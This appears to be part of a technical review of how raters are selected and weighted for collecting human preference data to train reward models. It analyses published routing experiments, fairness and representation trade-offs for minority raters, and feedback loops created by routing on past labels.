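Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, were among the first to test the choice of rater in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their learner had to balance a pole on a cart or make a simulated figure walk. Four simulated raters, each an expert on a different range of situations, compared clips of its behaviour, and a reward model learned from their choices. One version sent each comparison to the rater who was most reliable for it, using reliability values that the simulation supplied, and the other chose raters at random.

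Choosing the expert raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on the pole task and from 259 to 890 on the walking task. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call both gains significant, but each average comes from only five runs. The gain on the walking task is 6.8 standard errors, while the gain on the pole task is only 1.7 and could be due to chance. They don't test random assignment followed by weighting. They note that nobody can look up a real person's reliability on each comparison, and that their first attempts suggest estimating it is hard.

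Barnett and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which an algorithm learned from 21 simulated raters which restaurants to recommend. The raters' reliabilities were known and evenly spaced from 0 to 4. At each of 100 steps, the simulation drew two restaurants at random. For each rater, the algorithm calculated how accurate its estimates would be, on average, after that rater's answer, then asked the rater who would help most. Over 100 repetitions, this worked better than asking a random rater or always asking the most reliable one. All versions saw the same pairs and used the raters' known reliabilities to interpret their answers, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of rater. The paper shows the size of that difference only in charts.

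Freedman and colleagues let their algorithm decide when to ask for a comparison as well as whom to ask. They ran it 25 times on each of 20 simulated problems, with 1,000 steps per run. At every step, it either recommended an academic conference to a student or asked one of three professors which of two types of paper was more relevant. The version that chose the professor earned more reward and estimated the papers' relevance more accurately than a version that asked a professor at random. The random version typically failed to identify the best conference.

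But these professors differ far more in reliability than raters who have passed an entrance test. Their reliabilities are 0, 0.01 and 50. In the paper's example, the most relevant type of paper scores 8 and the least relevant scores 1. The first professor would pick the more relevant of these two types 50% of the time, the second 52% and the third practically always.

The version with random professors also seems to lack any record of who answered. Suppose two types of paper are equally likely to be the better one. An answer from the best professor provides one bit of information. If the algorithm asks a random professor and sees who answered, it gets a third of a bit on average, because one answer in three comes from the best professor. If it doesn't see who answered, each answer is right about 67% of the time and provides only 0.08 bits. Recording names would make random assignment about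 four times as informative, and choosing the best professor would triple that. The experiment doesn't separate these two gains.

Freedman and colleagues separately tested whether rater reliability can be learned. They simulated two raters with reliabilities of 0.01 and 1, asked them random questions over 1,000 steps, and estimated both reliabilities with a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. The method needs a pair of items whose correct order is known, much like a gold item. The simulation did not use these estimates to choose raters.

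A second problem shows that querying raters can cost more than it adds in reward. The "raters" were three kinds of Covid test with different prices and accuracies, and the goal was to find the best vaccine while keeping infections low. An algorithm that gave out vaccines at random and never paid for a test earned slightly more reward than the one that chose its tests carefully, but the random algorithm never identified the best vaccine.

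### When a noisier rater is more informative

In the restaurant simulation, the algorithm tended to choose very reliable raters at first, when it was learning which features people liked. It chose noisier raters later, when it was learning how much people liked those features, because raters' mistakes provide information about the strength of a preference.

Suppose we know that response A is better than response B, but not whether the difference is 1 or 3. A careful rater with β = 4 picks A 98% of the time if the difference is 1 and almost always if it is 3. If 20 labels from raters like this all favour A, the odds of the larger difference rise by a factor of only 1.4.

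A noisier rater with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. Out of 20 labels from such raters, we would expect about 15 for A in the first case and 19 in the second. Getting 15 would shift the odds towards the smaller difference by a factor of about 110, while getting 19 would shift them towards the larger one by a factor of 27.

The careful rater is still more useful when we don't know which response is better. If the difference is 1, a single label from the careful rater is right 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the noisier rater.

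The noisier rater's advantage disappears if we don't know how reliable that rater is. If 15 of 20 votes favor one option, a difference of 1 judged by raters with β = 1 fits the votes as well as a difference of 3 judged by raters with β = 1/3. The advantage also depends on the Boltzmann-rational model, in which mistakes become rarer as the difference grows. In Crowd-BT, reversals only remove information, so a rater who is closer to guessing is never more informative.

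Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable rater is not always the most informative one. They conclude that developers should not rely only on lawyers and judges for legal questions, because people from other fields can offer valuable insights, but the proof doesn't support this advice. All raters in their model share the same preferences and differ only in how noisy they are, so outsiders can be more informative only because they make more mistakes, not because they see the question differently. For typical comparisons between AI responses, greater reliability should usually help.

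### Choosing raters and comparisons together

Liu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, because they tested the choice of rater and the choice of comparison separately and together. In their main simulation, the algorithm collected 1,000 labels from 20 simulated raters, with 10,000 comparisons to choose from. Each rater had a known reliability between 0 and 2 for each of five topics. The table shows the distance between the estimated reward model's parameters and those of the true one.

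| What the algorithm chose | Error, one label at a time | Error, batches of 50 | Error, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 3.30 | 2.96 | 3.32 |
| Rater only | 2.16 | 2.11 | 2.21 |
| Comparison only | 1.48 | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| Both | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.35 |

An estimate's error usually falls with the square root of the number of labels. By that rule, choosing only the rater reduced error about as much as doubling the number of labels, and choosing only the comparison reduced it about as much as collecting five times as many. Once the algorithm chose the comparisons, choosing the rater as well added less. The extra gain was equivalent to 40% more labels when the algorithm picked them one at a time. With batches, which real projects use, it was equivalent to only 8% more labels for batches of 50 and 17% more for batches of 100.

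All of these errors are large. The true model has five parameters, one equal to −0.5 and four equal to 0.5, so setting all five to zero would give an error of 1.12, lower than any in the table. The simulation shows which labels were more informative, but not that any method estimated the size of the parameters well.

Liu and colleagues also tested the algorithm with incorrect reliabilities. They added random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3 to the true values before the algorithm chose raters, and performance remained stable. But all the errors were in the same direction, and the paper describes using the incorrect values only to choose comparisons and raters. A real router would also use them to interpret the labels.

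In another simulation, the algorithm's recommendations were better when rater reliabilities ranged from 0 to 3 than when they ranged from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a wider choice of raters. But the wider range also raises the average reliability from 0.5 to 1.5, which would help random assignment too.

### A test on real people's labels

Of these experiments, Liu and colleagues' test on PRISM comes closest to real preference labelling. They converted people's ratings into 42,306 comparisons and sorted the people into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics. They estimated each group's reliability on each topic, then treated these estimates as known and let the algorithm select 5,000 labels to train a simple reward model on top of a frozen language model.

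The next table shows two measures of the resulting reward models. The first is accuracy, averaged here over nine benchmarks, three of general chat and six of programming. The second uses the response that each reward model scored highest among the two to four responses to a PRISM prompt. The table gives the average score people had given those responses on PRISM's 100-point scale.

| What the algorithm chose | Benchmark accuracy, batches of 50 | Benchmark accuracy, batches of 100 | Score of chosen response, batches of 50 | Score of chosen response, batches of 100 |
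|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 62.7% | 64.4% | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Rater only | 64.0% | 64.6% | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparison only | 63.7% | 61.6% | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 68.3% | 68.1% | 69.7 | 69.8 |

Choosing only the rater made little difference. It beat random selection in 8 of the 18 individual benchmark results and did worse in the other 10. Its average gains at the two batch sizes were 1.4 and 0.2 percentage points. Batch size should not affect random selection, yet its two results differ by 1.7 points, so these gains are no larger than the chance variation between runs.

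Choosing both the rater and the comparison did better than random selection on 17 of the 18 benchmark results, with average gains of 5.6 and 3.7 points. It did better than choosing only the comparison on all 18, so the choice of rater seems to matter when the algorithm also chooses comparisons. In the simulation, by contrast, choosing the rater helped more on its own. The scores of chosen responses rose by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. Liu and colleagues call these gains statistically significant, but the score for random selection changed by 0.6 points between the two batch sizes.

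The experiment used stored data and chose between groups of people instead of individuals. PRISM's users rated responses in their own conversations, so most groups never judged most of the comparisons. The paper does not explain how the algorithm obtained a label after assigning a comparison to a group that had not seen it. If the statistical model generated those labels, some of the ratings were simulated and followed the algorithm's assumptions exactly.

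Liu and colleagues ran two more tests with language models as raters, on the public datasets Anthropic and UltraFeedback. Three models judged comparisons on five topics. Choosing both the rater and the comparison again produced the most accurate reward models, according to the paper's charts. When estimating reliability, the researchers required each model's values for the five topics to add up to 10, so all three models had the same average reliability. The algorithm could therefore gain only by matching models to topics. It could not learn that one model was better overall, which would be a router's first task with human raters.

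### Choosing raters or weighting their labels

A simpler method than a router is to assign comparisons at random, record who gave each label, and weight the labels during training. This doesn't require control over raters' schedules, and the developer can apply the weights after the project ends.

When two responses are nearly equal in quality, a label from a rater with reliability β carries β²/4 of information. If training weights labels correctly, the average information per label is the mean of β², divided by four. If training treats all raters alike, it is the square of the mean β, divided by four. The second figure is never larger than the first, and they are equal only when all raters are equally reliable.

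Suppose half the raters have a reliability of 1.5 and the other half 0.5. The table shows the information per label relative to random assignment without weighting.

| Share of work done by the better half | Training treats raters alike | Training weights by reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Weighting after random assignment helps about as much here as moving a tenth of the work to better raters without weighting. Giving the better raters all the work helps much more, but would double their hours. If every rater has a fixed workload, the better raters' share stays at 50%, and a router can gain only by matching raters to suitable comparisons. None of the reward-learning experiments limited how much work one rater could do.

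The gains are smaller when raters are more alike. If reliabilities have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, weighting adds 9% to the information from random assignment. Giving all the work to the better half of the raters adds another 44% if their true reliabilities are known. This extra gain falls to 36% if the router has to estimate each rater's reliability from 50 well-chosen gold items, with a standard error of 0.21. The gold items take 5% of the time of a rater who judges 1,000 items. Choosing raters can therefore add more information than weighting, but only if the good raters have time for the extra work.

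The experiments differ in whether they separate the two effects:

| Experiment | Was reliability known? | Did random assignment weight labels too? | Gain from choosing the rater alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No, learned | No | Not measured separately |
| *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* | No, learned | Yes | Mixed with the choice of pair |
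| Daniels-Koch and Freedman | Yes | No | Clear on one task out of two |
| Barnett and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Freedman and colleagues | Yes | Apparently not | Mixed with the lack of weighting |
| Liu and colleagues, simulation | Yes | Apparently | Error 34% lower, one label at a time |
| Liu and colleagues, PRISM | Estimated beforehand | Apparently | No clear gain |

The experiments that isolated the gain from choosing raters used reliabilities that were known or already estimated. The two experiments that estimated reliability during the project did not measure that gain separately.

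No experiment described here combines Thompson sampling, raters of unknown reliability and a fairness constraint. Valera and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with a fairness constraint, but all their judges were equally able. Abraham and colleagues simulated it with crowds of unknown quality, but without a fairness constraint. In the reward-learning experiments, nobody sent a new comparison to a human rater.

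A live trial could separate the effect of routing from that of weighting without much extra labelling. The organiser would split the comparisons at random, use the router to choose raters for one half, and choose raters at random for the other. Training on each half twice, with and without weights, would give all four combinations. The organiser would need about 5,000 labels in each half, on comparisons whose right answers experts had settled, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in label accuracy from 84% to 86%. The organiser would have to keep those answers from the router, which would not have them in ordinary use.

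## What would fairness require, and can the router deliver it?

The fairness constraint that Valera and colleagues designed for bail decisions kept the release rates of two groups of defendants close to equal. Preference comparisons have no defendants, so the constraint has to be redefined. People use "fairness" for two different aims in preference data. Group fairness means that the labels don't disadvantage the groups that the responses describe or whose language the responses use. Representation means that the dataset reflects the views of the people it is supposed to represent. A router could improve one while making the other worse.

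### Two definitions

Equal error rates are a better test of fairness than equal win rates. A direct copy of the bail constraint would require responses in a regional dialect to win as often as responses in standard spelling, but AI models may write the dialect badly, and careful raters should then choose against it. *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints* (Goel and Faltings, 2018) uses equal error rates for labelling tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. It aims for labels that are wrong equally often for Black and white defendants, counting false positives and false negatives separately.

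For comparisons, this means that labels should be wrong as often when the better response is in dialect as when it is in the standard variety. Checking this requires gold items. Matched pairs, which differ only in dialect, can be checked without gold items because the dialect version should win half the time if the labels are fair.

Representation can also be measured. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models instead of one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that prefer a response equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 80% of raters prefer response A, a single reward model that prefers A has a squared error of (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. Five reward models, four of which prefer A, have no error. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number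 of reward models needed for an average error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε, so a small set is enough.

The same definition works for a dataset if we replace the share of reward models with the share of labels, but sampling noise makes it hard to check whether a dataset meets it. With five votes on the comparison above, this noise alone adds 0.8 × 0.2 / 5, or 0.032, to the expected squared error. The organiser can estimate the noise over many comparisons and subtract it, but only if each comparison has at least two votes.

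The two aims conflict when the population is biased. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which non-Black raters were more likely to label African American English as toxic. A dataset that faithfully represented such raters would disadvantage speakers of the dialect. The developer then has to decide which aim comes first.

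### What are the raters there to do?

That decision depends on why the developer asks people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne, distinguishes three possible roles for raters. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. In the evidence model, raters help the designers learn facts or find out what a community thinks. In the authority model, raters have a right to settle the question because they represent the public.

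| What raters provide | Who should get the comparison | May the router reward agreement? | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | Should the tone be excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Yes | Is this medication dosage correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | No | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? |
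| Authority | A random, representative sample | No | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? |

Preferring raters with a good record suits the extension model. If the designers write the gold items, a rater with a high score judges as they do. Ouyang and colleagues worked this way and said that they were aligning InstructGPT with their own preferences. A good record is also a sensible criterion for factual questions, provided the router measures it against the facts. Even for those questions, Coyne sees a reason to use a variety of raters, because people outside a particular group may not foresee how a response would harm it.

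Giving more comparisons to raters who agree with the majority also undermines the authority model. Under that model, raters count because of who they are, so agreeing with the majority shouldn't earn them more influence. The preference also distorts evidence about a community's views, just as a poll would give the wrong result if the pollster stopped calling people with unusual opinions.

Coyne also warns against claiming one model while using another. If a developer advertised a representative pool of raters and then routed comparisons by agreement, the public would appear to be making a decision that the developer was still making.

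Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate kinds of question. For a router, this means asking raters about accuracy and offensiveness separately, instead of asking which response is better. The router could then assign accuracy questions based on raters' past reliability and draw raters at random for offensiveness questions. This would take more of each rater's time.

A study can draw people at random and still use an algorithm that learns. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited participants within 22 demographic groups. An algorithm chose which two AI models each participant compared, favouring pairs with the most uncertain outcome, but it did not choose participants based on their past answers.

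### How a minority comes to look unreliable

Suppose a pool of 100 raters includes a minority of 20 whose view differs from the majority's on 30% of comparisons. Each rater follows their own group's view 90% of the time and departs from it by mistake the other 10%. The router isn't given the right answers, so it infers them from the votes, and because 80% of the pool is in the majority, it infers the majority's view. Measured against that view, majority raters are right 90% of the time. Minority raters are right on 90% of the comparisons where the groups agree and 10% of those where they differ, so their overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%.

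A standard way to combine votes is to weight each one by the log odds that the rater is right, ln(p/(1 − p)). According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), this rule is optimal when voters err independently and their accuracy is known. It gives majority raters a weight of 2.20 and minority raters 0.66, so a minority vote counts 30% as much. One majority rater outvotes three minority raters, whose weights add up to 1.99. But the rule isn't optimal here, because the minority's supposed mistakes fall on the same comparisons and point the same way, so they aren't independent.

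The router's own weights are even less favourable to minority raters. In the logistic model, an unbiased rater's log odds of a right answer are βd, so at the same quality difference a minority rater's estimated reliability, β, is 30% of a majority rater's. The value of a label on a near-tie is proportional to β², so a minority rater's label is worth 9% as much as a majority rater's.

Thompson sampling gives minority raters some chances early on, but these soon become rare. Suppose the router tracks how often each rater answers correctly. When a minority rater has 13 right answers out of 20 and a majority rater has 18 out of 20, the router draws a higher value for the minority rater about 3% of the time. By the time they have 33 and 45 right out of 50, this falls to about 0.2%.

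If every rater has time for 25% more than an equal share of the work, the 80 majority raters can judge every comparison. The minority raters then get only a fifth of the comparisons that the router assigns at random. If random assignments make up 5% of the total, the minority's share of the labels drops from 20% to 1%.

On contested comparisons, the router reduces the share of votes for the minority's view from 26% to 11%, and nearly all of the 11% are mistakes by majority raters. A reward model fitted to these votes would score the majority's response 2.1 higher than the minority's, compared with 1.0 under random assignment. The majority's response scores higher either way, so a developer who wants the minority's view to affect the model also needs something like Halpern and colleagues' set of reward models.

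The outcome is more extreme if all the contested comparisons concern one topic, such as religion, and the router estimates reliability by topic. Minority raters then score 90% on everything else and 10% on religion. The log odds of 10% are −2.20, so when a minority rater picks response A, the weighted vote treats it as strong evidence for B. The router would still give their labels as much weight as the majority's, because its weights use β². Restricting β to positive values prevents the reversal, but the best estimate is then close to zero, and minority raters get almost no work on the one topic where they disagree with the majority.

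Reliability scores make similar mistakes with real labels. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common scores on two datasets whose organisers had identified spammers: DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and a survey of 207 crowdworkers. Instead of spammers, the scores often picked out people who disagreed with others. Removing fewer than 5% of raters worked best. With every score, removing more moved the average label further from the average of the genuine raters.

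Most spammers in these datasets were indistinguishable from other raters, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. A rater who always gives the most common answer can often agree with others, which a sincere dissenter can't do.

### Do groups differ in practice?

Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in the US and the UK compare 28 AI models, and found that rankings differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Participants also chose their own topics, so older people may have asked different questions rather than preferred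 different answers.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. They report that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. Some of these differences would disappear in comparisons, because a person who finds every response less toxic may still choose the same one as other raters.

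People within a group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings within each of the six groups used for training. Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic text than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. The choice of raters had a small effect, with differences of 3 to 5 percentage points.

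How developers combine the ratings also matters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority votes treat minority views as noise, and that agreement scores encourage organisers to remove the people who hold them. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for unanimous ratings only. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, so the number of training examples probably isn't the main reason for these differences. However, a drop in toxicity doesn't show that a minority is better represented.

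Not every study finds group differences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which action was preferable in each of a set of scenarios. Raters in all the demographic groups chose actions that showed a given trait about equally often. These rates are averages across scenarios, so two groups could have the same rate but choose such actions in different scenarios.

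Results for a whole pool can hide problems in the same way. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a language model's labels preserve what human raters agree on. Four models passed on DICES-350 as a whole, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. An organiser auditing a router should therefore check each group separately.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that methods for representing diverse preferences also assume that people have preferences on the question. The organiser could check this by showing raters some items more than once before setting aside work for a group.

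Even a representative pool of raters can choose only between the responses it is shown, so sending a comparison to a minority rater does little for representation if neither response reflects the minority's view. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in values within each country. The English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four responses to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

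### Reserving work for a minority

The simplest remedy is a quota. In the example with 100 raters, the router could reserve a fifth of the labels for the minority. A minimum workload for every rater partly achieves this without requiring anyone's demographic details. In the middle row below, the router guarantees each rater half of an equal share.

| Rule | Minority's share of labels | Labels that match the majority's view | Contested labels for the minority's view | Value of 1,000 labels after reweighting |
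|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1% | 90% | 11% | 215 |
| Minimum workload | 10% | 88% | 18% | 900 |
| Quota | 20% | 85% | 26% | 1,000 |

The quota appears to lower accuracy by five percentage points. If we judge each rater by their own group's view, accuracy is 90% in every row, so the quota doesn't lower it. The reduction would be real if minority raters scored 66% because they were careless.

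The last column assumes that the developer reweights the labels afterwards so that minority labels count for a fifth of the total. Petrova and colleagues use a similar adjustment to match census data. If 1% of the labels come from the minority, each minority label needs a weight of 20, and 1,000 labels give the developer as much information about the population's views as 215 from a proportional sample. If 10% do, the equivalent is 900. A modest minimum workload therefore achieves most of what a quota would, if the developer reweights the labels.

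Quotas for separate groups don't make the matching harder. If each comparison gets five labels, the router can reserve one for a minority rater and solve the same kind of matching problem. The quota can't be met if the group has too little time. For example, 20 minority raters who can each take 40 comparisons can cover only 800 of 1,000 comparisons. Minimum workloads can't be met if they add up to more labels than the budget allows.

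A quota can also fail even when the router meets it. Suppose half the minority raters differ from the majority on 10% of comparisons and the other half on 50%. Scored against the majority's view, the first half gets 82% and the second gets 50%. The router would fill the quota from the first half, who rarely dissent. To prevent this, it has to choose at random within the minority group or estimate reliability separately for each group.

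Separate estimates also show whether minority raters are careless. In the example, two minority raters agree with each other on 82% of comparisons (0.9² + 0.1²). Two careless raters who were each right 66% of the time, with independent mistakes, would agree on only 55%. Comparing minority raters with one another restores their estimated accuracy to 90%, so low estimated accuracy no longer steers the router away from them. The model also needs separate quality scores for each group, or it will still count one group's views as mistakes. Sun and colleagues also keep separate estimates, but for the groups that decisions are about rather than for groups of raters.

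This approach doesn't restrict who may judge what, so it never makes an assignment infeasible. But it needs more cases where several minority raters judge the same comparison. If the router picks three raters at random, all three belong to the minority less than 1% of the time, so the organiser has to arrange this overlap.

The approach also assumes that the organiser has divided the raters into the right groups and that members of a group don't share a bias. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. A smaller minority within the group would then look unreliable too.

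### Limiting bias towards a group

Goel and Faltings offer the closest published method for group fairness. Unlike the 2018 router, it doesn't need the risk of each case in advance. It first tests every worker on gold items for each group and each right answer. It then sets each worker's probability of receiving a task to maximize expected accuracy, within limits on the gap in error rates between groups, the share of work any one worker may do and the average price of a label.

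This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. A worker's chance of receiving a task doesn't depend on which group the task concerns, so the method avoids sending one race's cases to particular people, a practice that a reviewer of the 2018 paper had objected to.

For comparisons, the program could use matched pairs to measure bias. Suppose rater A is right 90% of the time but picks the dialect version of a matched pair only 40% of the time, while rater B is right 80% of the time and picks the dialect version 55% of the time. Without a constraint, the router gives A all the work, and the labels lean against the dialect by 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 2 points, A can do at most 47% of the work, and accuracy falls to 85%. If B leaned 5 points against the dialect too, no assignment would meet the tolerance. The bail constraint had the same weakness, because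 meeting it required both harsh and lenient judges.

A developer who controls the training loses less by correcting the bias than by constraining assignment. A's bias is about −0.4 logits, and a known bias of that size removes only 4% of the information in a label when the two responses are nearly tied. Constraining assignment is more useful for a public dataset, because its users may not correct the bias. Both methods assume that the dialect makes no difference to quality.

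Both also depend on how well the organiser can measure bias. Goel and Faltings prove a limit on how far the true gap in error rates can exceed the tolerance. With the 400 workers and 20 gold items of each type in their experiment, the limit at 95% confidence is 1.02, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. The real error is much smaller, since mistakes in estimating individual workers' error rates tend to cancel. If 100 workers share the tasks equally and have error rates of about 30%, the standard error of the gap is roughly 1.5 percentage points.

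In the experiment, Goel and Faltings simulated answers about defendants using the accuracies of real crowdworkers. When all workers charged the same price, their method was about as accurate as one that ignored fairness and had a smaller gap in error rates. Tightening either the tolerance or the limit on each worker's share reduced accuracy. They leave subjective tasks, which have no right answers, to future work.

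Checking a whole dataset takes fewer matched pairs than checking each rater. Five pairs from each of 100 raters give 500 choices, which measure the overall lean with a standard error of about 2 percentage points if all the raters do equal amounts of work.

A group can also suffer without any bias if comparisons about it keep going to the worst raters. *Paper Matching with Local Fairness Constraints* (Kobren, Saha and McCallum, 2019) describes this problem for academic papers. In its example, two reviewers have a suitability score of 0.9 for each of four papers, two others have a score of 0.1, and each paper needs two reviews. The total score is the same whether two papers get both good reviewers or every paper gets one good and one bad. A router that maximises the total could therefore choose the first arrangement, which leaves the other two papers with only bad reviewers.

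Kobren and colleagues add a minimum score for each paper and a minimum workload for each reviewer. This makes the problem NP-hard, so they use an approximation. It can miss a paper's minimum by as much as the highest single score, so a paper with a minimum of 1.0 could end up with 0.1. The organiser can check whether the minimums are achievable by letting the program split a reviewer's place between papers. If the program still can't meet the minimums, no real assignment can. The same check would work for quotas on overlapping groups, such as age and ethnicity.

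### The case for a single standard

Quotas make sense only if raters should answer from their own point of view, which Röttger and colleagues call the descriptive approach. In what they call the prescriptive approach, all raters apply the same written standard. In their experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Raters given detailed guidelines agreed with each other 93.7% of the time on average. A short definition alone did not raise agreement, which was 72.5% in that group and 73.9% among people asked for their personal feeling.

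Under a shared standard, a rater who departs from the rules is making a mistake, and the router may reasonably send that rater less work. The minority's view may still lose, but Röttger and colleagues point out that people can read written guidelines and challenge them. They can't do that with the weights inside a router. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, especially in style, and that using the designers' standard keeps responsibility for harm with the developer.

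However, whoever chooses the standard may ignore minorities. Guidelines also leave gaps that raters fill with their own judgement. They may raise agreement less for story comparisons than for tweet labels, because comparing two stories involves many qualities at once, while labelling a tweet is a single yes-or-no decision. High agreement also does not prove group fairness, since raters can all follow an unfair rule.

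Someone other than the developer could set the standard. Coyne discusses Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group of people chooses the principles and a language model applies them. Human raters could apply such principles too. The developer would draw the people who choose the principles at random from the population, and use the router only to find raters who apply those principles reliably.

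## What does routing by past labels do to the data and to the raters?

The router uses earlier labels to choose who gives later ones, so the labels it collects are not a random sample of the pool's judgements. Simple averages of these labels can be wrong even if every label is genuine. Routing also determines how much work each rater gets.

### Bad luck that later data never correct

Suppose raters A and B are both right 80% of the time. Each answers five gold items, and A gets four right while B gets two. The router gives the next 45 items to A because A did better. B never receives another item, so B's record stays at 40%. If A had started with five out of five, the next 45 items would have pulled A's record back towards 80%.

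This routing therefore corrects for good luck but not for bad luck. If the organiser repeated this project many times, breaking ties with a coin toss, the better starter's record would end at 81% on average and the other's at 70%. Their mean is 76%, four points below the true rate.

Thompson sampling would still send B an occasional item, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The router's posterior accounts for the error if its model and prior are right. After two right answers out of five, B's posterior is Beta(3, 4), with a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.17, which is wide because B has hardly been tried. But a developer could be misled by later ranking raters by their raw records, or by reading the average label as the average opinion of the pool.

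### Grading raters against their favoured colleagues

If a few raters supplied most of the labels behind the reward model, a router without gold items grades everyone else against them.

Suppose half the pool prefers long responses and half prefers short ones. The two halves disagree on 20% of comparisons, and each rater follows their own half's view 90% of the time. By chance, 55% of the first batch comes from the half that prefers long responses. The longer response then wins 54% of the votes on disputed comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.16 higher. Across all comparisons, raters who prefer long responses pick the response the model scores higher 90% of the time, and the others do so 74% of the time. If chance had favoured the other half, these figures would be reversed.

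The router now gives 80% of the work to the raters with the better scores. The longer response wins 74% of the disputed votes, and its lead in the reward model grows from 0.16 to 1.05, although no rater has changed their mind. The share of labels that agree with the model rises from 83% to 87%, which looks like an improvement in quality.

A joint model with a length bias for each rater would weaken this loop because it could attribute the disagreement to the raters, but only for features the organiser has listed. Gold items also break the loop if people outside the rater pool decide the answers.

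### Is it the topic or the rater?

Routing by expertise can make it impossible to separate a rater's bias from a feature of the topic. Suppose a lawyer judges all 1,000 comparisons about law and a musician judges all 1,000 about music. The lawyer picks the longer response 70% of the time and the musician 50%. Longer responses may be better in law, or the lawyer may be biased towards length. We could not tell which, however many labels we collected under the same arrangement.

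Sending 5% of each topic's comparisons to the other rater would let the developer compare the two raters on the same topic, with 50 labels per topic from the rater who doesn't usually label it. The standard error of the difference between the raters would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a bias of 20 points.

### Weighting by the assignment probability

If the router records the probability of each assignment, the developer can undo much of the distortion. The method is inverse-probability weighting. To estimate how often a rater would choose the longer response over all N comparisons, the developer calculates

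(1/N) × Σ y/π,

where the sum covers the comparisons that the rater judged, y is 1 if the rater chose the longer response and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the rater would get that comparison. A comparison with a probability of 10% counts ten times, because for each one that the rater judged, about nine similar ones went to somebody else.

| Prompts | Comparisons | Rater's chance of each | Labels | Longer response chosen |
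|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 80 |
| Creative | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 200 |

The raw rate is 280 out of 500, or 56%. The weighted estimate is (80/0.1 + 200/0.4)/2,000, or 65%, which is the rate at which the rater would make this choice across both kinds of prompt. The formula still works when the probabilities depend on earlier labels, as long as π is the probability at the moment of assignment.

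A router that estimates π by simulation must repeat the draw and matching about 10,000 times to estimate a probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value.

Raters who decline work complicate the calculation. Kang and Tay (2018), in *Task Recommendation in Crowdsourcing Based on Learning Preferences and Reliabilities*, give each worker a probability of accepting a task from each category. The chance of getting a label is then π times that probability. They assume that acceptance doesn't depend on whether the worker would have been right. If raters skip the comparisons they find hard, the weights won't correct for it.

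Weighting the labels to match random assignment recovers the average view of the pool, but it also restores the influence of careless raters, which routing had reduced. The developer therefore shouldn't automatically use these weights in training. A developer who fits each rater's reliability and bias, and trusts that model, doesn't need them. The weights are most useful for checking the model and for describing what the pool as a whole prefers.

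### How small can a probability be?

Weighting can't help when the probability is zero, as it was for B, because there are no labels to weight. Very small probabilities cause trouble too. To estimate the average view of a pool of n raters, each label gets the weight 1/(nπ). The variance of the weighted average is then roughly the ordinary variance multiplied by

(1/n²) × Σ 1/π,

where the sum covers all the raters. The table applies this to 10,000 labels from 50 raters, where the router neglects one rater and divides the work equally among the other 49.

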